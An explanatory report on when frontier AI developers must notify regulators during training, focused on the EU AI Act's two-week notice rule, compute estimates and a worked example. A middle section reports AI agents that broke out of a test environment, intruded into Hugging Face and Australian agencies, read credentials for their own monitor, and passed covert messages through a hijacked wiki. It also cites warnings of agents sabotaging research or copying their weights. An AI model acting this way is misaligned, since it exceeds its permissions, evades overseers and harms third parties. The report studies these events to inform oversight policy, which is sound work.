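# Notifying a regulator before a frontier AI model has finished training

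## What early notice is and the reasons given for it

Early notice is information that an AI developer gives a public authority about a model that has not finished training. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. Before any law required such notice, a government usually learned of a new frontier model from the public announcement, or sooner if the company volunteered the news (Belfield 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, can require notice before training ends. In the United States, a 2023 presidential order required companies to report the training they were planning. The government withdrew that order in 2025, and several American bills have since set a later point for notice.

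The case for early notice starts from how little outsiders know about the work inside AI labs, which developers themselves acknowledge. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside these labs. It offers three measurements to help, including how the company divides its computing power between activities. But a company that volunteers figures chooses which ones to share and can stop sharing them, whereas a legal duty sets what the developer must report and when.

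### From plan to release

Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that state-of-the-art training often takes tens of thousands of chips. Before training a frontier model, the developer has to secure those chips, decide the model's size and design, and assemble the data. Engineers usually run smaller experiments during this preparation. A state that asked for notice at this stage would learn that a large training run was coming, but it would have no model to examine.

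The pre-training run comes next. The training program feeds the model a very large body of text and other data, and gradually adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). According to Belfield, the most capable systems take months to train and use a large part of a company's computing power. Since developers constantly merge, shrink and retrain their models, regulators have had to decide when a given model begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and treat anything the developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model. The deadline for a notice could naturally fall at that start, or partway through the run when it crosses a legal threshold.

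During training, the developer can save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a public agency to approve frontier models, points out that evaluators can test these copies. A notice that came with access to a checkpoint could therefore be based on measurements, rather than only on a forecast, as it must be at the planning stage.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a post-training stage of reinforcement learning, in which rewards for good results teach the model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in computing would. A test on a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training may therefore badly understate what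 the finished model can do.

Internal use can begin before the public knows about the model. Staff may use a late checkpoint for programming or research while their colleagues are still testing it for dangerous abilities. Release comes last and takes two main forms. The company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the weights, the file of parameters, which anyone may then copy. A state could ask to be notified at first internal use, at the end of testing or at release. Notice at first internal use still counts as early if training is unfinished, as it may well be.

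### Training compute

A rule about early notice has to identify the important models before anyone can test them. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

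The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. One counts hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the average share of that peak achieved. A hypothetical 90-day run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and averaging half of that, would use about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its twelfth day.

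The other method starts from the model's design. For many large language models a simple approximation works:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads in training. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the corrections to the parameters. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

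A developer knows all these quantities fairly well before it starts, because it has to book and pay for the chips. The AI Act relies on this in *Recital 112*, part of its explanatory preamble, which states that developers allocate computing power upfront and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within a margin of 30 per cent, partly because some are made before training ends. Outsiders can check the numbers later, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists among the advantages of compute for lawmakers. Heim and Koessler add that the firms renting out chips could confirm usage without seeing a model's design or data.

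There is less agreement about which computing to include in the total, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) stresses that thresholds depend on the answer. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent, and that the largest addition they knew of was 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. The Commission counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler's figures date from 2024, and developers now rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which favours the Commission's approach.

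Compute is only a rough guide to danger. It correlates loosely with a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors), as loss does with capabilities and capabilities do with risk. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" and would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. It has become less reliable even for that purpose. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. That was the main threshold in the 2023 American order, so a notification duty with the same threshold would not have covered them.

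### How notice differs from other duties

Suppose a developer plans to begin a training run on 1 March. If the law requires only early notice, the developer sends the required information and can begin that day, whether or not an official has read it. If the law also imposes a 30-day waiting period, the developer must send the notice by 30 January and can begin on 1 March even if the authority hasn't replied. The delay is useful only if officials can do something during it, such as ask questions or use a power they have under another part of the law.

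A developer with a duty to submit a risk assessment before training must also give reasons to believe that the run is acceptably safe. Belfield models this on the "safety case" that operators of nuclear power plants prepare. The developer's version would include evidence about expected capabilities, security and plans for testing.

Under prior approval, a developer may not begin the training run until the authority agrees, so the authority's silence blocks the run instead of letting it proceed. Belfield compares this to the permission that regulators require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme in which an applicant would describe the model's architecture and training data in full and specify the number of operations in advance. The agency would first decide whether the project was significant enough to need a certification board.

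Unlike early notice, incident reporting requires a developer to disclose something that has already gone wrong. A company could report every incident without mentioning the model it plans to train next. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, includes an incident-reporting duty, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), summarises the three laws as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

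One law can combine several of these duties. Belfield expects notice to develop into risk assessment as models become more capable, and perhaps eventually into approval, which gives anyone who opposes approval a reason to resist notice too. But notice suits a government that does not yet know what to require, because it commits the state to rather little while it learns. Singer and colleagues write that regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while regulating too late may leave society exposed.

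### Four reasons for asking early

Supporters give four main reasons for early notice. Like the objections, these are mostly arguments about how a duty ought to work, and experience with actual laws may or may not support them.

Early notice gives a public authority time to prepare. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or computer intrusion requires specialists, and Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators start with limited expertise and access to information. The AI Act's preamble similarly says that notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to anticipate releases and lets developers engage with it early. For this purpose, the notice must give the expected dates of training and release, and enough about the model's likely abilities for officials to choose their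 tests. Officials could learn little from a compute figure alone except that a large model was coming.

Some risks arise before release. Thieves could copy the weights from the developer's servers, and a model used internally could do damage inside or outside the company. Belfield finds it untenable that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, when serious harm or theft is possible. A notice meant to address these risks would describe the security around the training run, the people and automated systems with access to checkpoints, and the planned internal uses. It would need updates because those arrangements change as the model improves.

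Other choices are easy to make before a run and hard to change after it. Taking material out of the training data later, for example, can mean repeating months of work. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about the architecture, compute, data collection and filtering, and training objectives of upcoming runs. Its list for biosecurity includes the decision whether to train on papers about dual-use biology, which is research that could serve medicine or weapons. This is the most demanding reason for early notice, because the notice has to arrive before the run starts and disclose some of the company's most valuable secrets. Even then, it achieves nothing unless officials have a view about the design and some way to press it on the company.

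Finally, a developer cannot recall the copies of a model's weights once it has published them. The AI Act's preamble singles out planned open-source releases because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release. For this purpose, the notice need only state whether and when the developer intends to publish the weights. This reason alone supports notice before release, but it does not show that the authority must be notified during training.

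### Objections

Critics point to the cost to companies and officials, which rises with the number of models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that under any such rule, regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Belfield replies that compliance would cost a small fraction of a frontier model's development budget, and that companies already assess risks when they plan a training run.

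Kolt and colleagues concede that secrets may leak to competitors or to malicious actors who intercept the reports. They propose sending details of training only to government, not to other developers, which leaves the government's own security as the weak point.

Forecasts made before training may be poor, because a developer can predict how much computing a model will use far better than it can predict the model's abilities. Kaplan writes that pre-training loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) extends the concern to the laws, nearly all of which assume that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress.

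Officials may also file the notice and do nothing because they lack staff, expertise or legal power. This objection is hard to address without adding to the worry about leaks. A notice short enough to be easy to write and harmless if stolen may contain too little for anyone to act on. One detailed enough to influence a model's design takes more work to write, is worth stealing, and can't be understood by an office that hasn't hired people with the expertise to read it.

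## Models that were used or caused harm before release

Frontier models can have significant effects before release, which weakens the case for a rule that starts only then. Developers' own documents show that staff often use the models for work weeks or months earlier, and in July 2026 a model that its developer never intended to release led an attack on another company.

### Use before release

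In an early case, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) takes this figure from the model's system card, the developer's published account of its abilities and risks. A government that waited for the release to examine the model would have started six months after OpenAI's staff got access.

Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", according to the model's system card, which Pistillo quotes. If a duty to notify a regulator had applied only once training ended, it would have taken effect after the internal use it was supposed to cover had begun.

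Pistillo finds signs of the same practice with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It seems to be normal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal testing and refinement before a possible release. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Those six weeks could have been useful to a cyber defence authority.

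Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a model for internal use only, "somewhat more capable" than the company's Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model is only 1.5 points ahead on one capability index, or about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates its lead, because Anthropic probably did not give a model with such a narrow purpose the usual range of general skills, and he presumes that it is several releases ahead for work inside the company. A notification rule that starts at release would never apply to such a model, however large its lead.

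AI companies may keep more models internal in the future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. This is a forecast from a small group, and participants also named reasons companies might release the models, such as the need to earn money from them and a culture of boasting about them. One participant described a company keeping its strongest model private and using it to train the cheaper ones it sells.

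### METR's argument

Long internal use is not dangerous in itself, but *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer merely possesses it or uses it internally. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published it in January 2025, when most developers' safety policies centred on testing before release, much as carmakers crash-test a car before selling it. METR accepts that this approach works for products that mainly endanger their users.

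Theft is the simplest example. A thief has no reason to wait for the release, and a test completed just before release can't protect weights that have already been copied. METR adds that training is harder to undo than use. A company can stop using a model internally or withdraw it from sale, which ends the risks from that use, but the weights remain worth stealing even if the company never trains the model further.

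Employees could also misuse a model whose existence few people know about. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could pursue goals nobody gave them. METR warned that such agents might sabotage AI research or copy their own weights out of the company, possibly during training.

The risks of using models before release are more pressing because models are used in AI research, where a company's strongest model may help build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because choices that outsiders cannot examine determine which products exist later, and how soon. Once a product is public, outsiders can at least find its faults and press the company to correct them.

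METR mostly recommended that companies act, by forecasting capabilities, testing for dangerous model behavior before widespread internal use, securing the weights, and publishing their policies on risks from development. Two months later, it advised the United States to prepare to require reports of training runs above some scale, if circumstances warranted it. METR also conceded that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft. This is a stronger argument against public announcements than against confidential notice to an authority, provided the authority can keep it confidential.

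In January 2025 this was an argument from how the technology might behave. It did not rest on any incident.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Without being told to, agents that were stuck on difficult tasks got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

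The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was Internal Model 1, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its involvement, it called Internal Model 1 "pre-release", but it clarified a week later that it had never intended to release the model. A duty to notify a regulator that starts at release would therefore have applied to Sol but not to Internal Model 1.

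In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

In May and June OpenAI started reinforcement learning runs for several research models. The trouble began during training, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server on 12 May. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Constantin writes that a monitoring alert followed on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, security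 staff repaired the server, but the people leading the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. The tests resumed, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked the intrusion to one of its models the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its team had first seen agents reach the internet.

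Public authorities received no early warning of the incident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, but that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

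The account of who knew what inside OpenAI comes largely from the company itself. That account is fairly unflattering, which makes it more credible, and Hugging Face separately reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its side. Still, Küsters observes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that everything the public knows depends on the two companies' willingness to disclose it.

### Late news in Australia and Germany

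According to Information Age (2026), in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian government waited longer, learning only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security*, reports that OpenAI's models broke into four Australian agencies. Whether or not those models were publicly available, the government could not respond to the Medicare breach for months because it did not know about it.

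In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts that outside researchers found. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it, and later filed an incident report with the European Commission.

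On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. The letter cites an OpenAI employee's remark, reported in *Time*, that related incidents had "been happening for a while". Months after the events, a US senator was relying on the company for basic facts about them.

### What early notice would have changed

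A notice that gave only a compute figure would not have prevented any of this, because it would not have included anything about agents leaving notes for one another on a server.

Notifying a regulator might have helped once Hugging Face raised the alarm on 16 July. An authority with a list of unreleased models and a contact for each could have called the few developers with models capable of such an attack and asked them to check their logs. OpenAI did not make the connection by itself until 20 July, and from 13 to 19 July its agents were also breaking further into its own networks. An earlier call could have shortened that by a few days. The benefit is modest because officials could have guessed whom to call without any notice. A notice would also tell them that a particular unreleased model exists, so that a company can't answer only for its public ones.

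Even this depends on the notice covering the right model. The Commission's guidelines treat later training as work on the same model. Under that approach, if OpenAI had built Internal Model 1 on a pre-trained model it had already reported, it would not have had to give a new notice for the reinforcement learning in May. Officials might then have had an old entry for the original model without knowing that OpenAI had turned it into something quite different.

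A fuller notice could have described the test environment and how it was monitored. Officials might then have asked who had the authority to stop an evaluation after an alert, which mattered on 27 June. But a developer can report only what it believes. In its first statement on the intrusion, OpenAI still described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment", and it would presumably have written much the same in a notice that spring. Regular updates would have been more likely to reveal the problem, since a team had seen it by late May. They would not have revealed everything, because OpenAI established that unauthorised communication between agents had risen during a training run only after the intrusion, when it reviewed the records with better monitoring tools.

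Notice has a clearer use for models such as Mythos Preview, where the concern is what outsiders will do with the model after release. Notifying a regulator when internal use began would have given it at least six weeks to arrange tests or warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Notice at the start of training would have come earlier, but with only a forecast of the model's abilities.

Many people who worry about these events would prefer duties other than notification before training ends. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the Hugging Face news by calling for mandatory disclosure of security incidents, among other measures. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst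 ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An incident-reporting duty can apply to a model of any size, released or not, and covers what officials most need to know. In the Medicare case, a deadline of a few days for reporting the incident would have helped the Australian government far more than a notice about training.

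Duties on internal use address the risk before something goes wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that outsiders need to know how much autonomy models have inside a company and what controls apply to them, whether or not the models are also public. That would include Sol, which OpenAI had released but was running internally with weaker safeguards. California already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

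This reply seems largely right for the events of 2026, but both alternatives have gaps. Incident reporting works only if the company notices an incident and recognises it as one. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June but didn't treat them as an emergency, and outsiders discovered the wiki. Reporting also depends on how an incident is defined. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but The Next Web notes that an episode with no demonstrated harm, like the wiki, has no obvious deadline. In the United States, a bill introduced a week after Hugging Face's announcement cites the intrusion as an example, but would require reports only of events outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The intrusion happened during a structured test.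 Küsters thinks the AI Act's reporting duty probably doesn't cover such tests either, and wants the Commission to explain how developers should report serious incidents that arise from them.

Duties on internal use have a similar definition problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that an unclear line between exempt research and regulated deployment lets working systems escape the rules. Internal Model 1 caused problems during training runs and evaluations, which a company could plausibly call research. A duty that began when staff put the model to practical use might therefore never have applied. Early notice has an advantage here because training itself triggers it. But an authority that had received such a notice would still have needed a separate rule to make OpenAI report what its team saw in late May.

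## The European Union's duty to notify within two weeks

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission once a model's training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The Act does not impose a waiting period or require prior approval.

### Which models the duty covers

The Act has a class for the most advanced models, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). Their developers have to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter this class by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model it judges equivalent, on its own initiative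 or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, but the model counts as a systemic-risk model until the rebuttal succeeds.

For now, compute is also practically the only thing that triggers a notice. Unless the European Commission changes the threshold or adds benchmarks, its guidelines require a developer to notify only when its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when it heavily modifies somebody else's systemic-risk model. A company that matched the world's best models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate that model, but it would have to learn about it some other way. This gap may grow as training becomes more efficient.

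The duty falls on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the Union market under its own name. Companies based outside the Union are covered if they do this. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union in the course of business, so it is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company never intends to release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

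### When the two weeks begin

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". Because of the second condition, a developer that knows its model will pass 10^25 FLOP can't wait for that to happen before giving notice. That condition is based on the point in recital 112 of the AI Act that companies allocate computing power in advance.

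Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a notice may be due before training is complete if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. This weakens an argument a developer could otherwise make, that its total training compute is not "known" until quite late because budgets change, hardware fails and companies abandon runs. The Commission also tells companies to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify without delay and within two weeks.

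The guidelines don't specify how long before the run a company must make the estimate. One company might do so months ahead, when it books the chips, and another might put off the formal calculation until the day before training. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a firmer starting point, the stage at which the developer commits resources to pre-training. It also calls for more clarity about how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. A commitment of resources is much easier for an official to date than the moment when a company came to know something, because it usually leaves contracts and internal approvals.

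There is also some legal doubt about whether the duty applies before training. Article 52 applies where "a general-purpose AI model meets the condition", and a plan to train a model is not yet a model. The Commission considers that a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. The notification must also include information showing that the requirement "has been met", which is impossible beforehand. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

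Still, the Commission has the stronger argument, at least in part. The words "will be met" would have no purpose if a notice were never due before a developer crossed the threshold. They clearly cover a developer that is halfway to the threshold and has already paid for the rest of the run. It is less certain that they also cover a developer that has booked the chips but not switched them on, though recital 112 supports the Commission because it relies on what companies know from their planning.

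The duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission expected notices within two weeks, by 16 August, from companies that had already trained, were training or were "planning on training" systemic-risk models for later release in the Union. Companies with models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the AI Act.

### A worked example

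Suppose a company plans a model with 300 billion parameters and intends to train it on 15 trillion tokens. The method based on the model's architecture, C ≈ 6 × P × D, gives:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The company can do this calculation as soon as it has settled the model's size and the amount of data, even before it has rented any chips.

The method based on hardware, C = N × L × H × U, adds the timing. Suppose the company has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to achieve 40 per cent of that peak on average. Each chip then performs an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 a second, or about 5.5 × 10^23 a day. So:

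Time to finish the run: (2.7 × 10^25) ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 49 days

Time to reach the threshold: 10^25 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

The Commission's 30 per cent margin of error makes no difference here. Even if the estimate were 30 per cent too high, the run would use about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the threshold, so the company could hardly claim to be unsure whether the run would exceed it.

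Suppose the company commits the chips on 2 March and starts training on 1 June. Its notice is due by 16 March if the two weeks run from the commitment, or by 15 June if they run from the start of training.

| Event that starts the two weeks | Latest date for the notice | State of the pre-training run on that date |
|---|---|---|
| The company commits the chips on 2 March, already knowing the planned total | 16 March | Starts in 11 weeks |
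| The company makes its first estimate on 31 May, the day before training | 14 June | A little over a quarter complete |
| The running total passes 10^25 FLOP on 19 June | 3 July | About two-thirds complete |

The latest deadline falls more than 15 weeks after the earliest. An official with a concern about the training data could raise it in March, while the company was still assembling the data. By early July the model would already have been trained on most of it. In the middle row, a company could follow the guidelines by estimating before the run and still notify after training had begun.

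If the deadline is counted from the day training crosses the threshold, it also falls later relative to the run as computing clusters grow. With about 35,000 of the same chips, the company would reach the threshold after roughly eight days and finish pre-training two weeks later, just as the deadline expired. With 100,000 chips, the whole run would take about eight days, and the deadline would fall nine days after it ended. The company would still have to notify "without delay", but any argument over a delay of days would come after the run was over. For large clusters, then, the duty produces early notice only if the two weeks start when the company plans the run.

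### What the notice contains

The notice can be very short. The European Commission asks in particular for the estimated compute, in FLOP to two significant figures, and for a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information. In the example, the company could report 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP and show the multiplication above.

The company would still have to add any later training it already planned, because the architecture formula covers only the pre-training run, while the threshold applies to the cumulative total. If it expected reinforcement learning to add another 20 per cent, it should report 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. All operations count equally, so a company cannot lower its total by training at lower numerical precision, as many do to save time and memory.

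Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform that protects the confidentiality of submissions, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A company that has not announced a model would presumably invoke that protection to keep the model off the list during training.

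The notice contains little information for the purposes described in recital 112. The AI Office is supposed to anticipate releases, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' list of contents mentions a release date. The recital stresses open-source models, but the list does not include whether the company intends to publish the weights. The list also omits the training data, the security of the servers and any plans for internal use. The phrase "in particular" gives the Commission some scope to ask for more, and the AI Office encourages companies to cooperate with it informally during training. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have further reporting commitments.

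The notice may also go out of date. If the company in the example doubled its compute budget in May, neither Article 52 nor the guidelines' section on notification would require it to correct the figure. The model would already be in the class, and the law treats 2.7 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 alike. The difference could matter a good deal to an office deciding how many specialists it will need for testing.

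### When the first estimate falls below the threshold

A company whose estimate is under 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify. The European Commission still tells it to monitor its actual and expected compute closely, during training and throughout the model's life, and to notify if it finds that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

Suppose a company expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Its estimate is allowed to be wrong by 30 per cent, so the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold. Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 could turn out to be over the threshold in the same way. The company may properly decide not to notify before the run and then discover from its records of chip use that it must.

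Later training can have the same effect. If the company used 8 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and then decided to spend 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the planned total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25. On the Commission's reading, the two weeks would start when the company could foresee this, which would normally be when it approved the extra training. The duty to monitor lasts for the model's whole life, so the model could also cross the threshold after release, while the company trained an updated version. The company would then notify the authority long after making the decisions that shaped the original model.

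A developer can also cross the threshold by merging models, without a new training run. If it combines the weights of two separately trained models that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission counts the computation used to train both, a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule for distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, is more lenient. The smaller model's total need not include the computing used to train the larger one. It does include the computing used to generate private training data with the larger model, but that may be a small part of the overall amount. A company could therefore use a model that took a very large amount of computing to train to produce a smaller, capable model whose own total stays below 10^25 FLOP. If the company did not release the larger model, the authority could receive notice only about that model, and only if the Act covers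 it.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 16 days of training on the same 16,000 chips. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must send its own notice, even if its own training used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

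### Contesting the classification

Article 52 lets a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP argue against its classification as a model with systemic risk. The provider can include with its notice "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

The most promising argument is usually that the model won't be among the most capable. Since training may not have started, the provider can rely on forecasts. The European Commission asks for actual or predicted benchmark results. A provider might predict them by training small versions of the model and extrapolating their scores to the full size. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as the architecture, the parameter count, the amount of training data and how the provider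 selected it, the training techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use.

A company that accepts the classification can send a single figure and the method used to calculate it, while a company that contests it has to disclose much of the model's design. The authority will therefore tend to get its most detailed early notices about models whose developers consider them unremarkable, and much less detail from a developer confident that it is building the strongest model in the world.

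The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will take into account how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should find this easier than the provider of one trained with 2 × 10^26. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as the technology improves. A model that would have been at the frontier in 2024 could be well behind it in 2027. For developers of middling models, the right to contest partly makes up for a threshold that has not changed, but the Commission has to assess each case.

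The Commission does not let a provider escape the classification by conceding that its model is highly capable but arguing that safeguards make it safe. This applies to existing safeguards and to planned ones, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the risk is still there and the provider must continuously assess and reduce it. That seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty to manage risks by describing how it intended to manage them, and no one would have a duty to check that it did. Companies can also reduce their safeguards, as OpenAI did for the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A company can still count its safeguards towards the duties that come with the classification.

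Sending arguments does not suspend those duties. If it did, a provider could use a weak objection to delay them during the months when oversight of a new model matters most, especially as Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. When the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft of the decision and lets it see the file and respond. If the Commission then rejects them, the extra duties are treated as having applied since the model met the condition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens when the model reaches the compute threshold.

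A company therefore benefits from giving notice early. In the example, a company that sent its arguments on 16 March would have 95 days before the model crossed the threshold on 19 June. If the Commission accepted the arguments in that time, the extra duties would never begin. A company that waited until the model crossed the threshold would have to comply with them while it argued.

Acceptance may not be permanent. The provider has to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information proves to have been substantially wrong, incomplete or misleading. That could easily happen with a notice based on forecasts. If a company predicted mediocre benchmark scores and the finished model was among the best, the Commission could reverse its decision. It could also designate the model on other grounds.

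### Failing to notify

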